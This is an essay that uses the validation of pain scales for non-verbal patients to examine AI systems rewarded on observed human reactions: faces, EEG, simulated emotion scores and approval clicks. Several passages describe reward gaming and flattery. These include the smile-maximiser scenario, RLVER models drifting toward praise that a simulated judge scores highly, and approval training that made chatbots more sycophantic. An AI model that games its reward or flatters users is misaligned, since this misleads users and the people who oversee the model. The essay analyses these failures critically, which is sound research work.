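# What pain assessment in patients who cannot speak teaches about rewarding AI on observed human reactions

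## How pain is scored in people who cannot report it

Observational pain scales are forms for estimating pain in people who cannot describe it. A nurse, doctor or trained carer watches the person for a few minutes, scores signs such as grimacing, moaning or stiffening, and adds the scores to a total. Hospitals and nursing homes use these scales for young children, for people with advanced dementia and for patients on ventilators, and researchers have been testing them for decades. AI developers can face a similar problem when they train a system on a number computed from someone's face, voice, body, brain signals, words or clicks of approval, assuming that the number shows how that person feels. Clinicians have worked with such numbers for much longer and have documented in some detail where they go wrong.

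### Pain and the evidence for it

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles the experience such damage brings. The 1979 definition referred to an experience associated with tissue damage "or described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the task force revising the definition wanted to remove the last phrase because it implied that a person had to be able to talk to be in pain. The task force's first substitute, "perceived as such damage", drew a similar objection because it might have excluded newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, all of whom the change was meant to include. In a letter to the task force, the philosophers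 Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea argued that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone else can tell.

According to the notes to the 2020 definition, pain is always a personal experience, and an inability to communicate does not rule it out. The notes also distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful or potentially harmful stimulus. A grimace, a racing pulse or activity in a sensory nerve is therefore evidence about pain, sometimes very good evidence, but not the pain itself. Nobody can check a pain scale against the pain itself. Herr, Anderson and colleagues (2024) state in *ASPMN 2024 Position Statement*, the current position of the American Society for Pain Management Nursing, that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists and that nurses have to make inferences from what information they can gather.

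Self-report, meaning what a person says, points to or marks about their own state, is the closest measure of pain, and clinicians try it first. It does not require speech. In *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients*, Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues (2026) studied people with breathing tubes in a Montreal intensive care unit. Those who were conscious reported their pain by nodding or by pointing to a picture of a thermometer marked from 0 to 10, with six faces alongside.

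*Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* (2019), a set of practice recommendations for nurses, covers newborns, toddlers and young children, people with intellectual disabilities, critically ill or unconscious patients, older adults with advanced dementia, and people at the end of life. But a diagnosis does not reliably show who can report pain. Of the 238 Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia studied by van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues (2021) in *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, 197 could say whether they were in pain and 177 could rate it with a number. About half of children with borderline, mild or moderate cognitive impairment can use a numerical pain scale, according to Shaban (2026), in *Pain assessment in non-verbal children with neurocognitive impairment*. In dementia, the ability to report pain declines gradually.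 IASP's *Pain Assessment in Dementia* (2021) recommends simple verbal scales, repeated instructions and plenty of time to reply in the early stages, and warns clinicians not to assume that silence in the later stages means no pain.

### PAINAD, item by item

The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale, or PAINAD, is one of the most widely used observational scales. Warden, Hurley and Volicer developed it on the dementia wards of a veterans' hospital in Massachusetts and described it in *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD)* (2003). Existing research scales required more training than nursing homes could provide, and one simpler checklist recorded only whether each sign was present, not how strong it was. So they borrowed categories from two existing scales, one for children's pain and one for discomfort in Alzheimer's disease, and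 added signs that experienced dementia clinicians had described. They made the total score range from 0 to 10 to match the familiar scales on which patients rate their own pain. Staff could learn to use PAINAD in two hours.

The observer watches the patient for five minutes, then scores each of five items 0, 1 or 2. The table condenses the wording on Compassus' *Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) Scale*, a printed form for staff.

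| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasional laboured breaths, or a short spell of rapid deep breathing | Noisy laboured breathing, a long spell of rapid breathing, or breathing that waxes, wanes and stops |
| Negative vocalisation | None | Occasional moan or groan, or low disapproving speech | Repeated troubled calling out, loud moaning, or crying |
| Facial expression | Smiling or inexpressive | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
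| Body language | Relaxed | Tense, fidgeting, or pacing in distress | Rigid, clenched fists, knees drawn up, pushing away, or hitting out |
| Consolability | No need for comfort | Settles at a voice or a touch | Nothing soothes or distracts |

Breathing is scored separately from any sound the person makes. Warden and colleagues found that the other items were more consistent with one another without it, but kept it partly because breathing changes in acute pain. Speech can add to the score if it amounts to muttering or swearing in a complaining tone. A smile and a blank look both score 0. Under body language, the observer ignores contractures, the permanent shortening of muscle that holds a joint bent, because a knee that never straightens is not evidence of pain that day. Consolability is the only item that requires the observer to act, by speaking to or touching the person and then scoring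 the response.

In a hypothetical example, a nurse watches an aide move an 86-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who no longer speaks, from bed to chair. As her legs swing over the edge of the bed, she takes a short run of fast, deep breaths (1) and groans once (1). She grimaces, creasing her brow and squeezing her eyes shut (2), and pushes the aide's hand away (2). The aide stops, talks to her and strokes her arm, and she settles (1). Her total score is 7. An hour later, sitting in the chair, she breathes quietly, makes no sound, keeps still and needs no comforting, but she is frowning (1), so her total is 1.

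*Which score most likely represents pain on the observational PAINAD pain scale* (2012) supplies the usual threshold. It recommends treating a total of 2 or more as probable pain and as a reason to try pain treatment. The recommendation draws on several sets of data from people with dementia in long-term care, comparing PAINAD totals with patients' own reports, carers' judgements and a second pain scale. The patient's score of 1 is below the threshold but is still a reason for the nurse to stay alert. Her transfer score of 7 is far above it, which is reasonable evidence that she is in pain but much weaker evidence of how severe the pain is. The printed form labels scores of 1 to 3 mild, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 to 10 severe, but it also notes that research has not substantiated those bands for this scale.

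The total also doesn't show why she pushed the hand away. She may have a sore hip, dislike strangers handling her, or have been afraid of falling. Warden and colleagues wrote that observers have to rule out causes such as resistance to care, sadness and anxiety before trusting a score, but acknowledged that pain can make any of these worse.

### Three other scales

Sandra Merkel and colleagues introduced FLACC, one of the two scales that PAINAD drew on, in *The FLACC* (1997), a study of 89 children aged two months to seven years who were recovering from surgery. The name stands for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, each scored from 0 to 2 for a total of 0 to 10. On Children's Health Ireland's *Pain FLACC Behavioural Pain Assessment Scale*, a child who responds to touch or talk within 30 seconds to a minute scores 1 for consolability.

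The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) scores adults in intensive care from 0 to 2 on each of four items: facial expression, body movements, muscle tension, and either how smoothly they breathe with the ventilator or, if they have no breathing tube, the sounds they make. Totals run from 0 to 8, and Shahiri and colleagues put the threshold for pain at 3.

The Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition scale (PAIC15) came from a European project that picked the best items from twelve older scales. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment* (Schreiber, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) lists all fifteen items, five each for the face (such as frowning and narrowing the eyes), the body (such as freezing and rubbing) and the voice (such as groaning and complaining). Each item scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 45. Van der Steen and colleagues recommend treating a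 total of 3 or more as a sign of possible pain in everyday screening, and 4 or more as a sign of probable pain in research.

### How researchers judge a scale

Reliability is the consistency of a score when the thing it measures has not changed. Smith and Harvey (2022), in *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, report several kinds of reliability separately for each scale they review. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between observers who score the same patient. Intra-rater reliability is one observer's agreement with their own earlier scores. Internal consistency is how closely the items of a scale rise and fall together. Researchers usually express each as a coefficient, where 1 means perfect consistency and values near 0 mean none. A high coefficient does not prove that the scale measures pain, because two nurses can agree perfectly when both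 mistake a frown of concentration for a frown of pain.

To test whether a score tracks pain, researchers compare it with a reference standard, a measure they treat as the truth. They prefer self-report, but when they cannot get it they often use another observational scale or an experienced clinician's overall judgement. The figures below can change a good deal depending on which standard researchers use.

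In this invented example, a nurse scores 200 residents on PAINAD and then asks them whether they are in pain. All of them can still answer.

| | Reports pain | Reports no pain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD 2 or more (flagged) | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| PAINAD 0 or 1 (not flagged) | 18 | 105 | 123 |
| All | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the measure flags, here 42 of 60, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 105 of 140, or 75%. The 18 residents in the lower left are false negatives, people in pain whom the scale misses, and the 35 in the upper right are false positives.

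A nurse looking at a flagged resident wants to know something else, namely how likely this person is to be in pain. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 42 of 77, or about 55%. Unlike the other two figures it depends directly on how common pain is in the group. Writing *p* for that proportion,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

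In the invented home, *p* is 0.3. On a ward where only one resident in ten is in pain, a scale with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 24%, so roughly three flags in four would be false. People who hear that a test is "70% sensitive" very often think that 70% of its flags are correct.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. If the nurse flagged only totals of 4 or more, she might catch 24 of the 60 residents in pain (40%) and wrongly flag 14 of the other 140, which would raise specificity to 90%. The right cut-off depends on its purpose. Someone screening a ward will usually accept false alarms to miss fewer people, whereas someone testing a drug wants the two kinds of error to be more balanced.

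To compare scales without settling on a cut-off, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen person in pain scores higher than a randomly chosen person without pain, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect separation. Van der Steen and colleagues follow a common convention in which 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable and 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent. Straight lines through the two invented cut-offs give an area of 0.74. The area depends only on how the scale ranks people with pain against people without it, so a scale could reach 0.9 and still give the same score to someone with a sore knee and someone with a broken hip.

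### When the score becomes a target

An affect score is any number computed from a person's observed reactions and taken to show how they feel, such as a PAINAD total or a count of approving clicks. In machine learning, the reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase, and an affect score can serve as the reward. A reward model is a separate model that developers train to predict human judgements or reactions, so that its output can be used as the reward. The policy is the AI system in training, seen as a rule for choosing what to do or say. A nurse who doubts a PAINAD total can look at the patient again, but a policy learns from the reward it gets, regardless of how the person feels.

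## How AI systems are rewarded on human reactions

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. No such score exists for pleasing or comforting someone, so developers use an affect score, computed with a formula or a trained model. Training that model requires reactions already labeled with the right answer, and the choice of labels determines what the score measures.

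*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers. It describes an agent, a program that acts in some environment, with no access to the true reward function. The agent learns an estimate of that function from human feedback, then looks for the policy that earns the most estimated reward. The feedback can be explicit, meaning that a person gives it on purpose, for instance by pressing a button, or implicit, like a facial expression that a camera picks up.

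The idea of building an AI's values from implicit feedback predates most of the technology. In his 2001 essay *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into much more capable machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in a 2008 book chapter that a recogniser trained on smiling faces might also give high scores to things that are not people. A powerful enough machine could then fill the world with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that any recogniser good enough for such a machine would easily tell a person from a picture. He may be right, but the machine would still pursue whatever its reward counts.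 The systems described below are far too weak for Yudkowsky's scenario, but they share its basic risk that the score can rise even when the state it stands for is absent.

### Faces

Facial rewards grew out of rewards that people gave by hand. In TAMER, a method developed by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The presses count as +1 and −1. In its simplest form, TAMER learns to predict them with the model

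predicted approval(*s*, *a*) = **w** · **Φ**(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, **Φ** is a list of numbers describing both, and **w** holds the weights that training adjusts. Since people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over the preceding moments, according to how likely each delay is. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted approval.

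People who train an AI by pressing keys press them often at first and much less later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether a camera recording people's faces could replace the keys. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of Super Mario Bros while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would help to train the character, although only the key presses did. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard comparing them with relatives and friends in the same room.

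The team kept the data of 498 visitors. It took the two seconds of video around each key press and trained a neural network to predict from the face whether the press was positive or negative, then tested the network on people who were not in the training data. Random guesses were right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction alone, 73% with the leaderboard alone and 78% with both. The best result came from people who were partly performing, since visitors exaggerated their expressions when they thought their faces counted, and competition also made their faces livelier.

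The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions, substituting the network's guesses for the key presses. In three of the four groups, the character learned only slightly more than it did from random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, it reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct. These results were simulated, because the faces in the videos were reacting to a character that was learning from key presses rather than from the network's guesses. The reference standard throughout was the key press, a deliberate judgment of how the character played. Li and colleagues did not try a live test, partly because someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the character.

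Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, ran a small live test with people who had not been asked to teach anything. They first filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The watchers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers could assume the watchers wanted it to do well. The watchers knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

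Software measured head position and the movement of facial muscles in every video frame. A neural network used a short sequence of these measurements from around each event to estimate the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The researchers gave the network no information about the taxi or the map so that they could reuse it for other tasks.

Six of the researchers also watched the faces themselves, next to a disguised version of the game, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. Their average rank correlation with the truth was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random ranking. The faces did carry information, but only the best of the six, who reached 0.57, clearly beat chance.

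The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance in new recordings of the same watchers. In the live test, ten new people each watched one episode while the taxi used their facial reactions to update its estimates of which objects were valuable. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random, which is a weak baseline. The researchers also tried the network on videos of people watching a robot sort rubbish. When they pooled all the watchers' reactions, its ranking of eight robot performances correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking.

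EMPATHIC uses faces to judge how well a task is going. Someone who winces when the taxi crashes has just lost money, and the wince is useful because it points to the crash. A good result means that the taxi avoids parked cars, not necessarily that the watcher feels good overall. A few systems have instead rewarded apparent feeling itself. Li and colleagues describe a tutoring robot, built by Gordon and colleagues, that worked with 34 preschool children over two months. Face-analysis software estimated how positive and how engaged each child was, and the robot's reward was a fixed weighting of the two. A chess robot by Leite and colleagues learned which kinds of empathic response to use from how a child's estimated mood changed after each one. These robots come closer to Hibbard's proposal because they are trained to raise the affect score.

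### Brain signals

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a mistake, the recording often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, so a person watching can in principle give feedback without doing anything.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a study from November of that year, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A decoder, here a small neural network, takes a stretch of EEG and estimates the probability *p* that it contains an error response. The neural reward is 0.5 − *p*, which is positive when an error seems unlikely and negative when it seems likely. The total reward at each step is

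total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*),

where the task reward covers only success and collisions, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. If the decoder puts the chance of an error at 90%, the neural reward is −0.4. With α at 0.3, that takes 0.12 off the total.

The team trained arms with different values of α and compared them with an arm that received only the task reward.

| α | Success rate | Collisions |
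|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Mean success rose from 0.22 without the signal to 0.37 when the signal's weight, α, was 0.3, then fell to 0.14 at α = 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm overcautious, which would also explain why it had the fewest collisions at 0.5. That is plausible, but the results vary so widely around each mean that we can learn little from the differences between neighbouring weights, and the collision figures are even less certain.

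The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so again nobody was watching this arm. The decoder's labels recorded whether that robot had made an error, so its reference standard was a known robot error, much as EMPATHIC's was a known game score. For each person, the team trained the decoder on the other eleven. This is a fair test of whether the decoder works on someone new, but it doesn't test whether people would react to the arm's mistakes in the same way, or whether their reactions would change as the arm improved.

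*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025) replayed EEG from the same dataset. Late in training, robot arms with the neural reward succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% for arms with only the task reward and 54% for arms with a detailed reward designed by hand. This suggests that a noisy signal can help a lot when the task gives almost no feedback. The largest of the three weights tested, 0.7, gave the best results, whereas in the November study weights above 0.3 made results worse. The neural reward was also slightly different, 1 − *p* instead of 0.5 − *p*. The two studies do not settle how much weight such a signal should get.

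Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, trained a self-driving policy using predictions of people's brain responses, so they did not have to record those responses during training. They first recorded EEG from people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning, and analysed the data of 20 drivers for the P3, a peak that appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising. A neural network then learned to predict from images of the road whether a driver would have a strong response, with 82% accuracy. They subtracted this prediction from the policy's reward, which also included a penalty of 100 for a collision and smaller terms for stopping and following distance.

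On the braking task, the resulting policies scored a mean of 79 out of 100, with a spread of 31. Policies that used a reward model trained on people's choices between video clips scored 66, with a spread of 39, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16. Each figure comes from only five training runs, so the lead over the clip-based method is uncertain. The P3 is also a sign of surprise and mental effort, which can accompany pleasant or frightening events. In this scenario surprise usually meant danger, so penalising it made sense. A system that learned to avoid surprising its passengers in general would not necessarily make them happier.

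Other teams are still testing whether a brain signal is informative enough to use. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) shone infrared light through the foreheads of 25 young adults to track blood-related changes in the front of the brain while they watched or controlled agents in three simple environments. The researchers labelled each moment by comparing the agent's action with those of ten near-optimal policies. Their models distinguished good play from bad more accurately than chance, but most did poorly on new people or tasks. The signal also lags events by about five to seven seconds, so it is hard to match to a particular action. The team has not yet used the signal as a reward.

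### Simulated feelings

Recording people is slow, and a language model may need to learn from many thousands of conversations. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, or SAGE (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent replaced the person with another language model. This model plays a character with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply, it writes down the character's inner thoughts, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes an answer that fits the character's new mood.

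The team built SAGE to evaluate chatbots and then turned it into a training method. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, set the reward for a whole conversation as

*r* = *e*ₜ / 100,

where *e*ₜ is the simulated user's emotion score at the end. A user who finishes at 80 gives a reward of 0.8. If the score drops to zero, the conversation ends early. The instructions to the simulated user define emotion as a mixture of enjoyment and engagement, so someone absorbed in an upsetting conversation has no obvious place on the scale.

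Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user wanted emotional support. On 100 separate test scenarios, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little of its mathematical ability, and its score for casual conversation rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

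During training, the model came to praise users and express empathy far more often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy, but it could equally be a move towards whatever this simulated user scores highly. By default, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to produce such responses would score well in both. The team calls the emotion rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score comes with written reasoning. This reasoning makes a score easier to trace, but it does not show that a person in the same situation would feel better.

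SAGE's validation has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the final emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that assesses how understood and respected a client feels. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, answer 12 of its statements by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, which the same model had also written by default. The high correlation shows that the model's emotion scores agree with its own answers about the simulated user. In pain-scale terms, this is closer to internal consistency than to a comparison with self-report.

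The team also tried a more demanding simulated user, which did not disclose its hidden intention and showed less emotion. Models trained with this user did worse. The best score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, and the score of a version that did not reason before replying fell from 61.7 to 19.8. Even when tested with the demanding user, the reasoning model scored 44.7 after training with that user and 59.6 after training with the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved or strict user gives a model early in training too little feedback to learn from. The experiment changed strictness and openness together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Still, it gives developers a practical reason to prefer expressive users, simulated or real, whose reactions may not represent other people's.

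### Approval and continued use

Most chatbot users encounter a simpler kind of affect score. A developer might count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, record which of two answers a user prefers, or check whether the user keeps chatting. Since no one can rate every answer a model produces in training, developers use a reward model to score answers in place of users.

For choices between two answers, reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model gives answer A a score *r*(A) and answer B a score *r*(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

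P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's recorded choices as closely as possible, and the policy then learns to produce answers with high scores. Zhuang and colleagues used this method to build the clip-based reward model in their driving study. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, choosing left, right or "cannot tell", which took about ten hours.

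The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would leave every prediction unchanged, so no particular score means "satisfied". Someone who dislikes both answers can still prefer one, and the reward model is trained only on that preference.

A reward model can be trained to predict how likely a user is to click thumbs-up, or whether the user will send another message. Developers usually check either kind of model by testing how well it predicts reactions they kept out of training. A model can pass this test and still be a poor guide to how people feel, because users may click thumbs-up on an answer that flatters them, or send another message because the last answer didn't help. Training on rewards of this kind has made some deployed chatbots more flattering.

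The best chatbot by human approval can also differ from the best by simulated emotion. Zhang and colleagues compared their emotion scores with Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Among the 2025 models they tested, GPT-4.1 ranked ninth on Arena but second on simulated emotion, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Arena and fourth on emotion. They interpret these differences as evidence that their score captures how people feel after a conversation, which votes on usefulness don't. But the two leaderboards also cover different kinds of conversation, and simulated users may respond to different things than real users do. To settle this, researchers would have to ask people how they felt after talking to each chatbot.

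## What an affect score is checked against

A pain scale can look excellent in one study and barely useful in another because the two studies compared it with different things. Researchers may compare a scale with another scale, self-report or an expert's judgement, or check whether its scores rise in situations that ought to hurt. Anyone testing a reward model built on human reactions has to choose among the same comparisons.

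### Four comparisons

Comparing a new scale with an older one is the easiest test, since it requires nothing from the patient. Researchers call the result concurrent or convergent validity. A high correlation shows that the two scales pick up much the same behaviour, which is useful if a ward wants a quicker form. Schreiber and colleagues cut the PAIC15 from fifteen items to six, which reduced the time it takes from about five minutes to two. The short version correlated at 0.87 with the full one and at 0.60 with PAINAD. The 0.87 is high partly because the full total includes the same six items. And if an older scale picks up something other than pain, a new scale that picks up the same thing will still correlate well with it.

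Agreement with self-report, often called criterion validity, uses information that the observer did not supply. Patients can misunderstand the question or forget what they felt, but they are reporting on their own state. However, researchers cannot run this test in the people the scale is meant for, because those people cannot answer. They have to run it in people who can, and even a very good result applies to the intended patients only if a grimace means the same thing in both groups.

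An expert's overall judgement can take in things that a scale leaves out, such as a recent fall or how the patient usually behaves when upset. But the expert usually sees the same face and hears the same moans as the person filling in the scale, and may be that person. Some of the agreement between the expert's judgement and the score may therefore come from the expert's trust in the scale.

Researchers can also check that scores rise when something painful happens, which many call a test of discriminative or discriminant validity. Failing this test would be strong evidence against a scale, but passing it shows less, because washing or turning a patient changes much besides pain, including fear. Van Herk, van Dijk and colleagues (2009), in *The Rotterdam Elderly Pain Observation Scale (REPOS)*, filmed 174 Dutch nursing-home residents at rest and during activities such as washing and dressing.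 They chose a cut-off of 3 because it best separated activity from rest, then recommended it as a sign of pain. But the cut-off detects pain only to the extent that those activities hurt and rest does not.

Patients may well be in pain at rest, too. Gélinas, Bérubé and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults*, used a soft touch on the forearm as one of their painless procedures. The touch probably hurt nobody, but of the intensive care patients who could answer, 48% reported pain before it and 44% during it.

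A scale can pass some of these tests and do badly on others. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale* (2022), Dunford, West and Sampson analysed PAINAD scores from 230 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Observers agreed almost perfectly with one another, and scores rose when patients moved. But the scores agreed only weakly with patients' own ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 (a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no association). Dunford and colleagues concluded that the results raise concerns about PAINAD's validity in general hospitals. Three years later, Schreiber and colleagues still described PAINAD as highly valid, "especially in terms of agreement with self-reported pain".

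### The PAIC15 against three standards

Van der Steen and colleagues tested one scale, the PAIC15, against three reference standards in largely the same people. Forty-four doctors training in elderly care collected the data in 37 Dutch nursing homes and did most of the observing themselves. The 238 residents had dementia, severe in about a third of them, and their average age was 86.

The observer watched each resident and filled in PAINAD, then the PAIC15, then a scale of general discomfort. Next, the observer asked whether the resident was in pain at that moment and, if so, how bad it was from 0 to 10. Finally, the observer made an overall estimate, which could draw on everything seen and heard so far. About two months later, 137 of the residents repeated the assessment.

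The table gives the first assessment. Sensitivity and specificity are for a PAIC15 cut-off of 3.

| PAIC15 compared with | Correlation | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD (2 or more counts as pain) | 0.72 | 0.87 | 91% | 55% |
| Observer's overall estimate | 0.28 | 0.69 | 85% | 50% |
| Self-report | 0.09 | 0.58 | 69% | 49% |

The PAIC15 separates people with and without pain very well when judged against PAINAD, but little better than chance when judged against the residents' self-reports. The 95% confidence interval for the area under the curve in the self-report comparison is 0.49 to 0.67, which includes the chance value of 0.5. The self-report row covers only the 197 residents who could say whether they were in pain. Restricting the other two comparisons to those residents changed the areas for the first assessment by less than 0.05, so the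 difference in samples does not explain the gap.

The correlation of 0.09 makes the scale look a little worse than it is. It uses the residents' ratings of intensity, and 150 of the 177 were zero, so even a very good scale could not have come close to a correlation of 1. The area under the curve is the fairer figure because it uses only the yes-or-no answer, but it is still poor.

| | Reports pain | Reports no pain | All |
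|---|---|---|---|
| PAIC15 3 or more | 33 | 76 | 109 |
| PAIC15 below 3 | 15 | 73 | 88 |
| All | 48 | 149 | 197 |

Of the 197 residents, 48 (24%) reported pain. The rate was 30% (33 of 109) among those who scored 3 or more on the scale and 17% (15 of 88) among the rest. A doctor who treated everyone who scored 3 or more would treat 33 residents who reported pain and 76 who said they had none, and would miss another 15 who reported pain.

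The likelihood ratio expresses the same result in one number:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.69 / 0.51 ≈ 1.35.

A positive score multiplies the odds of pain by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. Here the odds rise from 0.32 (48 to 149) to about 0.43, or a 30% chance of pain. A stricter cut-off of 4 or more does not help, because the share of flagged residents who reported pain is still about 30% (25 of 82), and the number of missed residents rises from 15 to 23.

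With PAINAD as the standard, the chance of "pain" rises from 28% to 44% after the same score of 3 or more, and falls to 6% after a lower score. These figures alone would make the scale look much better.

The PAIC15 and PAINAD were likely to agree, because one observer usually completed both within a few minutes and both count grimaces, moans and tense movements. The PAIC15 also correlated at 0.69 with the discomfort scale, almost as strongly as with PAINAD, although the team had expected a figure between 0.30 and 0.50. So there is nearly as much evidence that the PAIC15 measures discomfort of any kind as that it measures pain.

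Results were somewhat better at the second assessment, when the area was 0.69 against self-report and 0.78 against the observer's estimate. Van der Steen and colleagues suggest that knowing the resident better helped. It may have, but the confidence intervals for the area against self-report overlap between the two assessments, and the correlation with self-rated intensity was still only 0.06.

### When the scale and the patient disagree

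A low correlation does not show which of the two measures is wrong. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* reports that self-report appears to be valid in mild dementia but may not be in people who score below 18 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. A resident may answer "no" because the question is confusing. The Dutch doctors also showed the intensity scale only to residents who had first said yes, and van der Steen and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have missed some valid reports as a result.

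Still, the residents' answers were not just noise. Their ratings of their own pain correlated at 0.47 across the two months, compared with 0.57 for the PAIC15. These figures allow a rough correction for random error, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.09 / √(0.47 × 0.57) ≈ 0.17.

The correction is probably too large, because it treats every real change in pain over two months as an error. Even so, the correlation stays low. The correction cannot account for consistent errors, such as those from a resident who answers "no" to every question.

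Patients without dementia provide a better test, because a scale should agree well with their own pain ratings if confused answers were the main problem. CPOT, the intensive-care scale, often does when something painful is happening. Li, Ocay and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients*, tested it in 24 patients aged 11 to 17 on the day after spinal surgery. A research assistant scored each patient during a gentle touch on the forearm and while a nurse turned them in bed, then asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10. A CPOT total of 2 or more detected self-rated pain of at least 4 with 61% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

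Those percentages correspond to 19 of the 31 observations with pain and 16 of the 17 without, so 19 of 20 flags were correct. That share was high partly because pain was so common in this group. If only 24% had been in pain, as in the Dutch homes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 77%, still far above the PAIC15's 30%. But the 94% specificity rests on only 17 observations, and one more false positive would have reduced it to 88%.

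The adult results are similar but less striking. Gélinas and colleagues had usable answers from 77 brain-injured patients while staff turned them in bed. A version of CPOT adapted for such patients detected pain with 77% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Its total scores correlated with the patients' ratings of pain intensity at 0.63 during the turn, but at only 0.43 just before it.

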